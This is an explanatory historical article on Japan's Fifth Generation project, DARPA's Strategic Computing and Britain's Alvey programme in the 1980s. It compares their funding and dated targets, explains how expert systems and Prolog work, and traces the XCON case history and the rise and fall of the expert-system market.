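# Government AI megaprojects of the 1980s and their promised timelines

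## The three programmes and the computing ideas behind them

In the early 1980s the governments of Japan, the United States and Britain each began a large research programme in advanced computing and artificial intelligence (AI). Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, set out to build a new kind of computer for reasoning with stored knowledge. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced Strategic Computing in October 1983. It aimed to develop "machine intelligence" for the armed forces: a driverless reconnaissance vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-planning system for aircraft-carrier groups. Britain's Alvey programme, which ministers announced in April 1983, paid companies and universities to collaborate on information technology research.

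Planners in Tokyo and Washington also wrote down what their machines would be able to do and by when, so their forecasts can be compared with what happened.

### Japan's motive and the alarm abroad

In 1979 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) asked a committee of professors, engineers and company managers what computers the country would need in the 1990s. *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981), published by the semi-official Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), gave the committee's answer. Until then, Japanese makers had followed foreign designs, especially those of IBM, the American company that dominated the industry. JIPDEC wanted Japan to lead instead of playing "catch-up", partly because a lead in computing would give the country bargaining power abroad.

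JIPDEC also based its case on resources. Japan produced about 15 per cent of the energy and 0.3 per cent of the oil it needed, could not feed itself, and expected 12 per cent of its people to be 65 or older by 1990. But it had plenty of educated workers, so JIPDEC proposed to cultivate information as a resource comparable to food and energy.

The computer scientist Brian Gaines gave the project a more commercial explanation. In *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, he argued that chip factories were heading for a glut, because their 1984 output already came to some 25 chips for every person in the world and only consumer goods could absorb much more. He reasoned that ordinary consumers would buy computers only if using one took no technical skill, and inferred that this was why the Japanese were interested in speech, pictures and everyday language. JIPDEC's own list of reasons, however,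 began with low productivity in farming, fishing, distribution and public services.

The Japanese presented their plans to foreigners at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. The following April they opened the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), the Tokyo laboratory that ran the project. According to Gaines, the announcement shocked Western computer scientists because it came from an unexpected source and gave AI a standing it did not yet have in the West. Some of the alarm arose because much of the press confused the project with a separate one that MITI was also funding, to build very fast machines for scientific arithmetic in direct competition with American supercomputers.

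Britain was the first to react. A British delegation of academics, civil servants and businesspeople attended the Tokyo conference and came home favouring a national programme over a share in Japan's. In 1982 the government set up a committee under John Alvey, a technology director at British Telecom. According to Hansard (1983), the official record of debates, ministers told Parliament that the industry had asked for the committee amid "mounting concern" about overseas competition.

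The best-known alarm in Washington came from *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and pioneer of expert systems, and the writer Pamela McCorduck. In a magazine version, *The fifth generation* (1984), they argued that whoever led in knowledge technology would have an unequivocal advantage in trade and war. They thought Japan might have that advantage by the mid-1990s, and that the United States, which had pioneered the technology, had no plan. Feigenbaum told a House committee in June 1983 that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing", according to *What is DARPA's Strategic Computing Program?* (2019).

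Some details in the same magazine article fit the warning less well. It gives a first-hand account of a visit to ICOT in August 1982, when the institute had forty researchers at long tables, a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and four terminals connected to a larger machine elsewhere. A minority of the staff came from firms that expected the project to become an international embarrassment and had lent people only under pressure from MITI.

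The book came too late to influence the British government, whose Alvey committee had been at work since 1982. The Pentagon had also started before Feigenbaum testified. The task force behind the Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* dates from a letter of 20 January 1983, and a manuscript titled *DARPA Program in Strategic Computing and Survivability* (1983) dates from April. The Tokyo conference came before all of this and may well have prompted it. The book and the testimony more probably helped win support for a programme that officials were already drafting. In the same years, American companies formed a joint research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), and the European Community launched its own collaborative programme, ESPRIT.

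### Dates and money

| | Fifth Generation project | Strategic Computing | Alvey programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | MITI, through ICOT | DARPA | Department of Trade and Industry, Ministry of Defence, Science and Engineering Research Council |
| Public launch | October 1981 (plans); April 1982 (ICOT) | October 1983 | April 1983 |
| End | 1992, then a two-year follow-up phase from April 1993 | 1993 | 1988 on the original five-year term; 1990 in some accounts |
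| Planned spending | About $450 million of government money over ten years | About $600 million for the first five years | £350 million over five years, about £200 million of it public |
| Actual spending | About ¥54 billion | Just over $1 billion | Yearly figures: £2.8 million from the defence ministry in 1984–85; £28.3 million expected from the two ministries in 1985–86 |
| Size | 40 researchers at the start; about 100 engineers in all | 92 projects at 60 institutions by 1985 | 47 approved projects by June 1984 |

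The Japanese totals differ more in dollars than in yen. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, which implies 130 yen to the dollar. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* gives about ¥54 billion over 11 years. Another total, a little under ¥57 billion through 1994, is only about $320 million because it was converted at a rate near 178. It probably includes some of the follow-up phase, in which the centre was to spend two years spreading the project's results (JIPDEC, 1993). The $450 million in the table is the seed money that Feigenbaum and McCorduck reported the Japanese government intended to spend, and they expected companies to match or even double it.

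DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) budgeted $50 million, $95 million and $150 million for the programme in fiscal years 1984 to 1986. That left about $305 million of the $600 million for the next two years, whose budgets DARPA marked "to be determined". *What is DARPA's Strategic Computing Program?* and Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* both give a figure of a billion dollars for the whole decade. Both rely on the same history of the programme, by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, so they count as one piece of evidence.

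Alvey's figure of £350 million is the least comparable of the three because it includes industry's share. According to Hansard (1983), the industry secretary, Patrick Jenkin, told the Commons that companies would do £300 million of the research and universities £50 million. He said the government would pay around £200 million of this, but only if industry contributed its share. Spread evenly over five years, £200 million would have been £40 million a year. For 1985–86, the trade department expected to spend £18 million and the defence ministry planned to spend £10.3 million, according to Hansard (1985). The research council's money was additional.

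Accounts disagree about Alvey's dates mostly because they count different things. Five years from the announcement would take Alvey to 1988, and in January of that year a defence minister still described it in the present tense as a five-year programme (Hansard, 1988). Accounts that date it from 1984 to 1990 seem to count the research itself. Officials were still negotiating contracts for the first 47 projects in July 1984 (Hansard, 1984), and projects that started late would have run past 1988.

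### What "fifth generation" meant

Engineers grouped computers into generations by their components. The first generation used vacuum tubes, the second used transistors, and the third used integrated circuits, which put several transistors on one chip. The fourth used very large-scale integration (VLSI), which put hundreds of thousands of transistors on a chip. The Japanese planners instead defined the fifth generation by what it would do: solve problems by inference, manage large stores of knowledge, and converse with people in speech, pictures and ordinary language.

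The label "fifth generation" had a poor record in forecasting. Gaines reprinted a 1974 analysis in which Frederic Withington predicted a fifth generation of computers from 1982 on, with magnetic-bubble and laser-holographic memories. Ordinary semiconductor memory displaced bubble memory, and the interactive languages he expected in the fifth generation had arrived during the fourth.

### Rules and inference engines

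All three programmes built on the expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists to problems in one narrow field, and one that companies were beginning to sell. It has two main parts. The knowledge base holds the rules, each an if-then statement. The inference engine is a general program that compares the rules with the known facts and draws conclusions. Three rules for a car that will not start show the method:

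1. If the engine does not turn and the headlights are dim, then the battery is flat.
2. If the battery is flat and is more than five years old, then replace it.
3. If the battery is flat and the alternator belt is loose, then tighten the belt and recharge the battery.

Suppose the driver reports that the engine does not turn, the headlights are dim, the belt is loose and the battery is two years old. The inference engine looks for a rule whose conditions all hold and finds only rule 1. That rule "fires", adding "the battery is flat" to the list of facts. On the next pass, rule 2 fails because the battery is too new, but both of rule 3's conditions now hold, so it fires. No other rule applies, so the program gives its advice and stops. It can also list the rules that fired to justify the advice. A mechanic can add a fourth rule without rewriting the inference engine.

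DARPA valued the flexibility of expert systems. Its plan described a radar that was supposed to track aircraft through any manoeuvre. The enemy sent planes over the horizon in groups of four that suddenly split in four directions, and the radar jittered around the midpoint until it had lost them all. The fix was logically simple, but programmers back home needed several days to write it and get it to the field. DARPA hoped expert systems would let people change the rules quickly as conditions changed.

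The method had two drawbacks. First, people had to extract the rules from experts, which DARPA already called the most time-consuming part of building a system. This difficulty became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Second, the method took a lot of computing time, because every new fact may satisfy the conditions of other rules, so the engine has to check the rules again. According to DARPA, the average system in 1983 had 2,000 rules and fired 50 to 100 a second, and one firing could take tens of thousands of machine instructions. At 20,000 instructions each, 100 firings a second require 2 million instructions a second.

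### Logic programming and measures of speed

Japan's planners chose logic programming as the common language of their machines. In a conventional program the programmer spells out the steps. In a logic program the programmer writes statements, and the computer looks for a way to prove an answer from them. Here are two lines of Prolog, the best-known language of this kind:

```
metal(copper).
conducts(X) :- metal(X).
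```

The first line means that copper is a metal. The second means that anything, X, conducts electricity if it is a metal. If a user asks whether copper conducts electricity, Prolog matches the question with the left side of the second line and replaces X with "copper". It then only has to check whether copper is a metal, which the first line confirms, so it answers yes. Prolog can also use the same two lines to answer a question that nobody planned for, such as what conducts electricity, and the answer is copper.

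The Japanese measured speed in these small steps, or syllogisms. JIPDEC defined one LIPS (logical inference per second) as one syllogism per second, and estimated that a computer of the time needed 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions to perform each one. American planners counted instructions, in millions (MIPS) or billions (BIPS) per second. The two sets of estimates roughly agree. DARPA credited the most powerful conventional machines with 30 to 40 MIPS, which is 30,000 to 400,000 LIPS by JIPDEC's conversion, and JIPDEC put existing machines at about 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS.

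These units measure how fast a machine reasons, not how much useful knowledge it has. A computer could run the two lines about copper a million times a second and contain no other knowledge. DARPA gave a similar caution about its own measure, rules per second, which it offered "for comparison purposes only" because later rules would be more complex than those of 1983.

### Why the planners wanted parallel machines

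Nearly all computers of the time had a single processor that carried out one instruction after another. Engineers made these machines faster mainly by speeding up their circuits, and the planners thought this approach was nearing its limits. JIPDEC pointed to the speed of light, which limits a signal to 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. DARPA expected circuit improvements to make such machines at most 20 to 30 per cent faster each year. Over a decade that compounds to a factor of between 6 and 14, but both sets of planners wanted gains of a thousandfold or more.

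A university robot shows why the planners wanted so much computing power. It used a camera to find its way down corridors, and its computer needed 15 minutes to work out each metre of travel. DARPA calculated that the robot would have needed about a thousand times the computing power to move at walking pace.

Parallel processing, in which many processors work on parts of one problem at once, seemed to offer the needed speed. VLSI was expected to make processors cheap and plentiful. Logical inference also seemed to suit parallel processing, since several rules may lead to the same conclusion and different processors can try them simultaneously. Faster materials were an alternative, but JIPDEC left them to another project because they would take too many years to mature.

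The weak point was practical knowledge of parallel systems, which DARPA admitted was "still very limited". The few commercial machines with more than one processor had only a handful. More processors help only if programmers can divide the work among them, and a step that needs the previous step's result has to wait.

### What counts as a promise

"Promise" here means a capability that an official plan set a date for. DARPA called such capabilities "functional objectives" and assigned each to a fiscal year. For example, its vision systems were to recognise simple terrain with crude objects in 1986. JIPDEC set 1990 as the target year for complete prototypes, so the abilities it specified for those prototypes are also dated 1990.

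Some predictions were hopes rather than commitments. JIPDEC saw "indications" that fifth-generation computers might make farming and fishing productive enough for Japan to feed itself, but it gave the project no task to achieve this and set no date. It also believed that robots in the 1990s would have senses and intelligence close to those of people. This prediction is closer to a commitment because it names a decade, but it still counts as a hope because it appears in a chapter on the technology's effects, not in the list of things to be built. Statements by outsiders, such as Feigenbaum and McCorduck's mid-1990s date for Japanese supremacy, are evidence of what people believed at the time but did not commit MITI or ICOT to anything.

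DARPA also qualified its plan, saying that it expected changes as the technology developed and that an underwater vehicle might replace the one on land. These qualifications loosen its commitment to particular demonstrations, but it is still possible to check whether a machine could do in 1986 what the plan scheduled for that year.

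## What the case reports and sales of expert systems showed

When planners in Tokyo and Washington wrote their targets, most of the evidence that expert systems worked came from a few American programs. The best known were DENDRAL in chemistry, MYCIN in medicine, PROSPECTOR in geology and XCON, which the minicomputer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used in its factories. DARPA had a stake in XCON because it had sponsored the research behind the program's language.

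### DENDRAL, MYCIN and PROSPECTOR

Feigenbaum's group at Stanford began DENDRAL in 1965 to help chemists find the structure of organic molecules. The chemist supplied a formula and a mass spectrogram, which records the masses of the fragments a molecule breaks into. DENDRAL used the data to rule out some structures and generated candidates from the rest. It then predicted each candidate's spectrogram and rejected the candidate if the prediction did not match the real one. *Expert Systems* (Chang, Melamud and Seabrook, 1983), a report for clients of the British consultancy Butler Cox, repeated the claim that DENDRAL rivalled human experts on several families of molecules. It added that DENDRAL's designers had to rewrite large parts of the program as its knowledge changed.

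MYCIN, also from Stanford, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics. It had about 500 rules, half for blood infections and half for meningitis. MYCIN worked backward from a suspected organism, unlike the car-repair example, which worked forward from the facts. It looked for rules that would confirm the organism, checked their conditions and prompted the doctor for any missing facts.

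Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so each rule carried a number for its strength. If a patient with weakened defences had blood containing rod-shaped bacteria that did not hold a standard stain, one rule pointed to a species of *Pseudomonas* with a certainty of 0.6. Experts rated their belief and disbelief in a conclusion separately, and the program subtracted the disbelief from the belief to get the number, so a belief of 0.95 and a disbelief of 0.20 gave 0.75. Critics objected that this looked like probability theory but lacked its mathematical basis.

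In a blinded trial published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979, eight specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing which ones MYCIN had chosen. They rated MYCIN's treatments acceptable 65 per cent of the time, against 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for those of five specialists on the medical faculty. MYCIN and the five specialists each received 80 ratings, and MYCIN beat the best of the five by two, so the trial is better evidence that it matched specialists than that it surpassed them.

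Doctors never used MYCIN routinely. One possible reason, which *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) gives for medical expert systems generally, is that diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so automating it saves little. PUFF, a narrower program, did better and was in daily use at a San Francisco hospital by 1983. Its builders took MYCIN's inference engine, without its medical knowledge, and added 250 rules for interpreting lung tests.

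PROSPECTOR, from the research institute SRI International, estimated how likely a site was to contain a particular kind of ore. A consultation cost about $15, but adding knowledge was expensive. The US Geological Survey, which sponsored the work, estimated that the system would need at least 150 types of deposit to cover Alaska alone. By mid-1983 it held information on about 36, and only half of those were ready to use. Richard Duda, one of its builders, told Chang and colleagues that each type took six months to add, so 200 types would take 100 person-years. His estimate assumes that the knowledge already in the system would not make later types faster to add. He thought the proper goal for the next 20 years was a program that would generate the rules itself from information typed in by a secretary.

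### XCON's test and its first year of work

DEC let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Before assembly, someone had to check that the parts would work together, add any that were missing and draw up a layout. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate this with conventional programs. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then wrote an expert system to do it. He called it R1, and DEC later renamed it XCON. *The Formative Years*, which McDermott published in 1981, is an unusually frank account of the project.

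In October and November 1979 DEC ran the program on its 50 most recent orders, and six experts checked the output. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than human configurers normally worked out. The experts were impressed, and DEC put the program to work in January 1980. Many people at DEC expected that it would soon configure at least 90 per cent of orders correctly.

Instead, from May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five classes. Three were errors in XCON: wrong rules, missing rules and wrong descriptions of components. The other two were orders typed in incorrectly and complaints about configurations that were in fact correct. If each report concerned one problem, XCON was making mistakes on about 24 per cent of orders. That matches the rate in the test, 12 mistakes in 50 orders,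 even though McDermott and DEC's engineers had corrected the mistakes found there. McDermott's explanation was that the program had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, and new ones kept exposing gaps.

XCON did get much better. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, and its savings were estimated at $25 million a year, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a page of Middlesex University lecture notes. McDermott had already told Chang and colleagues in 1983 that the program was repaying its initial investment every three months. They pointed out that it built on seven years of research at Carnegie Mellon, so a company starting from nothing would have paid more. Even so, these savings would easily have covered the cost of the 14 people maintaining the program in 1982.

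### How the rules multiplied

| Date | Rules in XCON | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Special cases added |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten in a newer version of its language |
| December 1980 | 850 | New functions and corrections |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | DEC takes over maintenance |
| 1983 | 2,500 | Handles all VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
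| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change each year |

The first rows show the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. McDermott built the prototype in about three months, from two manuals and conversations with a DEC engineer. It could configure simple orders, and he guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed, but it had only a third. To find the rest, he ran orders through the program and showed the output to experts. When an expert spotted a mistake, the two discussed when the program's action was wrong and what it should have done, and McDermott wrote several new rules. He needed this slow procedure because the experts could not list everything they knew, and noticed that something was missing only when they saw the program go wrong. For two parts of the task, they swore that they had told him everything, but they were mistaken.

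Besides its rules, XCON needed eight to ten facts about each of 420 components. No single source at DEC had them all, and collecting them took someone another three months.

The users then changed the task. DEC had wanted the program to add missing parts to incomplete orders, which were about a fifth of the total. But when a factory received such an order, its staff assembled what they could and asked the customer about the rest, so they had no use for a layout that included parts nobody had ordered. McDermott and two colleagues made the program configure these orders a second time without the added parts, which took about 50 more rules. Special requirements for large customers took 100, floor plans took 100, and fixing gaps revealed by problem reports took 100. These additions account for the growth from 500 rules to 850 in six months.

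McDermott was encouraged that XCON's new functions needed almost no changes to the existing rules, which was the advantage claimed for expert systems. But adding rules also made the program harder to understand. When he and three colleagues rewrote it in 1980, they eliminated about 150 of its 750 rules just by removing redundancy and finding simpler general rules. He expected it to need rewriting again.

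DEC had to learn to do this work itself. It planned a group of 12, and its programmers each took about three months to become proficient in XCON's language. In *R1 And Beyond*, the DEC engineer Polit wrote that the group needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before it could take over. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. To get enough maintainers, DEC later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

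By 1987, maintaining XCON had become an enormous job. If half of its 6,200 rules changed in a year, someone had to revise about 60 a week and make sure that each revision still fit the other rules. New products caused many of the changes, so the work would have continued even if the experts had told the programmers everything they knew. DEC was satisfied with XCON's performance but found the program increasingly difficult to change, and developed a new rule language for its successor.

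### What a few successes could not show

XCON's developers were also unusually lucky to start with DEC's newer VAX computers. DEC had a bigger configuration problem with its older PDP-11 family, which had more than ten times as many components and looser constraints on how they fitted together. McDermott and his colleagues almost started there, and he later thought that if they had, DEC would probably never have adopted the program. He called the VAX "a perfect size" because it was hard enough to be interesting but not hard enough to strain the methods of the time.

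The other famous programs also worked in narrow fields. Chang and colleagues listed 41 principal expert systems, 22 of them from Stanford, and judged that only XCON had had a real commercial impact. Their list leaves out projects that failed before anyone heard of them. The case reports established that a rule-based program could match experts on a well-chosen problem, but they gave no success rate for problems chosen less carefully. In 1983 nobody had run a very large rule base long enough to know what its upkeep would cost.

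They also showed little about brittleness, the tendency of expert systems to give unreliable answers at or beyond the edge of their knowledge. The car-repair rules in the previous section have this flaw. If mud makes the headlights look dim and the starter motor has failed, rule 1 still concludes that the battery is flat, whereas a mechanic would wipe the lights. The obvious remedy was to have programs reason from basic principles, but Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, found that such programs were usually too slow for large real problems and were used only for research. The more practical programs relied on knowledge that experts had put into words, and mostly used ready-made tactics to apply it.

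Some AI researchers worried about all this in public. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel at the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who wrote XCON) opened the panel by imagining a worst case in which, five years later, Strategic Computing would collapse, the Fifth Generation project and every start-up would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. Some people called this the "AI Winter". He did not think this or even a milder version was likely, but he wanted the field to guard against it.

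Roger Schank, also of Yale, was gloomier. He expected large companies to staff AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject, lose patience with the results and complain to senior people in the Defense Department. Ten years earlier, when a colleague warned him that he was promising too much, he had replied that he could do the things he had promised in ten years. "I haven't done them," he told the audience. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University disputed that faster machines running 30,000 rules would be enough. DARPA's plan had set a target on that scale.

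When someone in the audience asked for successful expert systems other than R1, which was "fast becoming ancient history", John McDermott named three from other companies but said he did not know how much anyone used them or what they saved. He could vouch only for a few more at DEC. He predicted that the list would be much longer in a few years, and that disappointed customers would become better informed instead of giving up on AI. Ronald Ohlander, from DARPA, expected a shake-out among makers of AI machines and expert-system companies, but thought government funding would continue and probably increase.

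### The boom and the fall of the Lisp machine

The shake-out took about three years to arrive, and companies spent heavily in the meantime. Senator puts the investment at around $1 billion in 1985. Butler Cox Foundation's *Expert Systems in Business* (1987) collected market researchers' estimates for 1986, which ranged from $400 million to $1 billion in the United States and from $80 million to $160 million in Europe. Estimates this far apart suggest nobody had a reliable count. The same researchers expected European spending to grow five to ten times by 1992.

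Large firms such as IBM, General Electric and General Motors built expert systems for their own use. Four young American companies, Teknowledge, Inference, IntelliCorp and Carnegie Group, led the market for consulting and for "shells", expert systems without a knowledge base. By 1987 Western Europe had at least 100 suppliers, and the United States had more than twice as many.

Much of the early software ran on Lisp machines, workstations built to run Lisp, the main language of American AI research. Symbolics was the leading maker, and Texas Instruments, Lisp Machine Incorporated and Xerox also sold them. In 1983 the oil-services company Schlumberger intended to buy 150 to 200 Xerox workstations, at about $35,000 each, to run a single program that interpreted measurements from oil wells. The order would have cost about $5 million to $7 million.

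The market then worsened. *Expert systems* (Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, 1988), an excerpt from a study by the market research firm Ovum, called 1987–88 "a terrible period". The four leading American software companies had all lost money and cut staff. Symbolics, until then the biggest company in AI, suffered an equally sharp reversal, and most of the British pioneers were also losing money.

Cheap general-purpose computers undercut the Lisp machine in two ways. First, companies such as Sun and Apollo sold workstations running the Unix operating system to engineers of every kind, and the Lisp machine makers, with far fewer customers, could not keep up. Second, suppliers rewrote their expert-system tools in C, a widely used general language, which made the tools faster and easier to connect to a company's other programs. Once the same tool ran on a Sun workstation or a good personal computer,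 buyers had little reason to pay for a special machine.

Software sales also shifted toward cheaper products. Johnson and colleagues found that in 1987 sales of single-user tools costing $3,000 to $10,000 overtook sales of those costing $30,000 to $100,000. The collapse of the Lisp machine is therefore weak evidence about expert systems themselves, because many customers who left that expensive computer went on building expert systems on a cheaper one. The losses at the software companies are stronger evidence. Senator attributes them to the bottleneck in acquiring knowledge, which made up most of the cost of an expert system and which an empty shell left to the customer.

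### What British surveys found

Surveys of users can correct the bias towards famous successes, but only if they include more than enthusiasts. None of the British surveys drew a random sample. For the 1983 report, Chang and colleagues deliberately spoke to more than 20 people who had built or used expert systems, including John McDermott and Duda. The report concluded that expert systems would not revolutionise data processing within five years, that a typical one might cost $1 million or more, and that most companies should limit themselves to small experiments. This caution carries more weight because the people interviewed had good reason to be optimistic.

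Four years later Butler Cox reversed its advice and said the technology was ready to use. Its consultants interviewed 58 organisations, most of which used expert systems or intended to. They also had replies from 104 of the firm's subscribers, mostly large organisations. Only 13 per cent of these subscribers had a working expert system, while 62 per cent were still developing or trying one out. The Butler Cox Foundation acknowledged that few systems anywhere were bringing substantial business benefits.

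Its most impressive numbers came from suppliers. It sent questionnaires to 80 of them, and the 20 that replied claimed 4,400 applications, 3,500 of which came from two suppliers. Nearly a third of the applications supposedly had at least 5,000 rules or the equivalent. Even without the two biggest claimants, that would mean nearly 300 programs about as large as XCON, which had taken DEC seven years and a dedicated staff to build up. Either the suppliers were exaggerating or they counted rules very differently.

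A survey of British business users supports that suspicion. *Expert systems in UK business*, by D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, updated a 1984 study for the Alvey programme. They picked 15 organisations that they thought would have interesting experience, among them British Gas, Shell, Rolls-Royce and several consultancies and software houses. They left out all banks, which they thought were not ready to talk. The most experienced companies had only 8 to 12 expert systems in use, a slightly larger group had two to five, and some well-known companies had yet to deliver any. The average British company must have had fewer, since the survey sought out leaders. But the survey may have missed some of the better systems, because firms talked most freely about their simplest ones and may have kept others secret.

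The projects were small, with teams averaging two or three people, and a typical system took between three months and two years of one person's work. British Telecom's program for repairing office telephones had 270 rules and took less than ten days of the expert's time. A British Gas program that predicted corrosion in wells cut half a day's work to a few minutes.

These British companies complained little about the bottleneck. Their experts were articulate and enjoyed talking about their work, and maintaining the rules was far less trouble than maintaining large conventional programs. According to D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, the companies avoided projects where an expert's knowledge was hard to extract and chose easier ones, which explains why their experience seems to contradict DEC's. They profited from problems too small for the bottleneck to matter. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins also warned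 that a large application had to be designed as one from the start, not grown from a small one.

### Failure or absorption

On one reading, expert systems became ordinary software rather than failing. Senator points out that rules became a feature of Oracle and other database systems, and that companies came to use them as one component among many. This change began before the slump ended. Some of the professional programmers whom D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins met were adding expert knowledge to existing products without telling their customers, and a common remark was that "it is only another software technique".

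The best evidence of growth comes from banks, which were missing from that survey. In the second quarter of 1988 Johnson and colleagues contacted 29 American and European banks that led in this work, and 19 had expert systems in operation. Of the 12 they studied closely, at least seven had started within the previous year. One Californian bank said a program for detecting card fraud had prevented $144,000 of losses in a single weekend. As late as mid-1987, banks' "operational" systems had often turned out on inspection to be trials. Ovum, which sold its research to this industry, forecast growth of more than 30 per cent a year well into the 1990s, but also reported that too many projects still produced nothing useful.

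The absorption argument is right about the technique, and John McDermott's prediction of a longer list of successes came true, but expert systems did not fulfil the larger hope. Even Senator, who describes the absorption in detail, classes them among the booms that ended in disillusionment, because people had expected much more than a component. Most of the surviving business needed neither the large stores of knowledge nor the new computers that planners in Tokyo and Washington had in mind. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins guessed that shells for personal computers made up 70 to 80 per cent of the products installed in British companies, and British Telecom's telephone-repair program ran on an ordinary IBM PC with 640 kilobytes of memory.

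## What Japan's planners promised for the 1990s

In autumn 1981, Japan's planners at JIPDEC published 26 research themes, ranging from machine translation to chip design, and set numerical targets for most of them. They expected the resulting computers to be in wide use during the 1990s.

The report was preliminary, but the committee's members had influence over the project. They included managers from Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and Toshiba. The chairman, Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo, presented the report with his colleagues as the keynote of the Tokyo conference, and it opens the published proceedings, Moto-oka's *Fifth Generation Computer Systems*. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the committee's group on basic theory, became director of ICOT's research centre.

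### The targets and their conditions

JIPDEC set an interim target for most capabilities for the middle of the project and a final one for the 1990 prototypes. Among the applications, only question answering had its own interim deadline, which was five years.

| Capability | Interim target | Final target | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference speed | None for the full system | 100 million to 1 billion LIPS | Maximum speed, on the largest machines |
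| Knowledge base | 2,000 rules, 1 million data items | 20,000 rules, 100 million data items (100 gigabytes) | Finds the knowledge needed for an inference within several seconds |
| Machine translation | 5,000 words | 100,000 words, several languages, 90 per cent accuracy | People edit the other 10 per cent; total cost at most 30 per cent of human translation |
| Question answering | 2,000 words, 1,000 rules | At least 5,000 words and 10,000 rules | Prototypes for specialised fields; users of the interim system clear up ambiguities themselves |
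| Typing from speech | Several hundred to several thousand words, simple sentences | About 10,000 words | Corrects errors and produces readable sentences |
| Spoken conversation | Several thousand words | About 10,000 words | Grasps the meaning of questions and converses naturally |
| Recognising speakers | 50 to 60 people | Several hundred people | Within a practical time |
| Pictures | 10,000 items, at about half the final speed | 100,000 items | Stores a picture in a few seconds and retrieves one in a tenth of a second on average |
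| The board game Go | Amateur 10 kyu | Amateur 1 dan, the first of the advanced grades | None |

The inference target was 1,000 to 100,000 times the speed of the machines of 1981. It applied only to the largest machines, while a personal machine for logic programming was to reach 100,000 to 1 million LIPS. The planners were slightly inconsistent about the target's lower limit of 100 million LIPS, since their detailed specification for the parallel logic machine starts at 50 to 60 million.

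The planners expected to reach these speeds with dataflow machines. In these machines, each operation starts as soon as its inputs arrive instead of waiting for its turn in a fixed sequence, so many processors can work at once. JIPDEC specified 1,000 to 10,000 processors that would together carry out 1 to 10 billion instructions a second. But it also equated one inference with 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions, so even 100 million LIPS, the slowest speed in the target range, would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second. The fastest dataflow machine would reach that speed only if each inference took no more than 100 instructions. The planners presumably expected special hardware to reduce the steps per inference, but they did not estimate by how much.

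The project's best-known number also depended on an unsolved theoretical problem. JIPDEC wanted dataflow at the core of the logic machine but admitted that the theoretical basis for combining the two was incomplete. Its fallback was to build a dataflow machine for a different kind of programming language and then look for a way to connect it to the logic machine.

The target of 20,000 rules was about three times what XCON had in 1987. JIPDEC knew that AI research had not got beyond small vocabularies and narrow subjects, and it gave three reasons. The most damaging, it thought, was that computers designed for arithmetic were too slow at inference. Researchers also tended to lose interest once they had solved a problem in principle, and preparing the data and programs took a lot of labour.

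DEC's experience with XCON suggested that the bottleneck was the labour of getting knowledge from experts. A faster machine would not have shortened John McDermott's conversations with them. The Japanese planners wanted their final system to learn by induction, drawing general rules from examples, which might have eased the bottleneck. But they set no target for how much it should learn.

Press accounts repeated the translation target more faithfully than the others. JIPDEC asked for 100,000 words and 90 per cent accuracy, but it did not define accuracy. If it meant 90 per cent of words, a 20-word sentence would contain two errors on average, and editors would have to correct most sentences. If it meant 90 per cent of sentences, they would have to correct only one in ten. The limit on cost is easier to check, because a company can compare its bill with what human translators would have charged.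 The system also had to handle the whole job, from compiling the text to printing the translation.

The planners noted that researchers had once thought translation would be easy, and that work on it had declined when it proved too difficult.

JIPDEC's 1981 targets for speech specified vocabularies but not a level of accuracy. At least one popular account credited the project with a goal of 95 per cent accuracy on continuous speech, but that figure is not among the targets. The general speech system had to handle speakers it had never heard before, work in almost real time and speak both Japanese and English, but its vocabulary only had to cover frequently used words, computing and one branch of science or technology.

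The target for "picture and image understanding" was mostly about storage and retrieval. A program could meet the figures in the table by storing 100,000 pictures and finding them quickly, without recognising anything in them. JIPDEC also wanted people to communicate with the computer through pictures as complex as machine drawings and medical photographs, but did not specify how well the computer had to interpret them.

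### Three stages

JIPDEC divided the work into initial, intermediate and final stages and proposed setting and reviewing targets every three to four years. ICOT settled on stages of three, four and three years. It opened in April 1982, so these stages would end in the spring of 1985, 1989 and 1992.

The 1981 plan was for prototypes in 1990, but the project began in 1982 and was scheduled to last ten years, which moved the deadline to about 1992. 1990 is the right date for testing the committee's forecast, but 1992 is fairer for judging ICOT.

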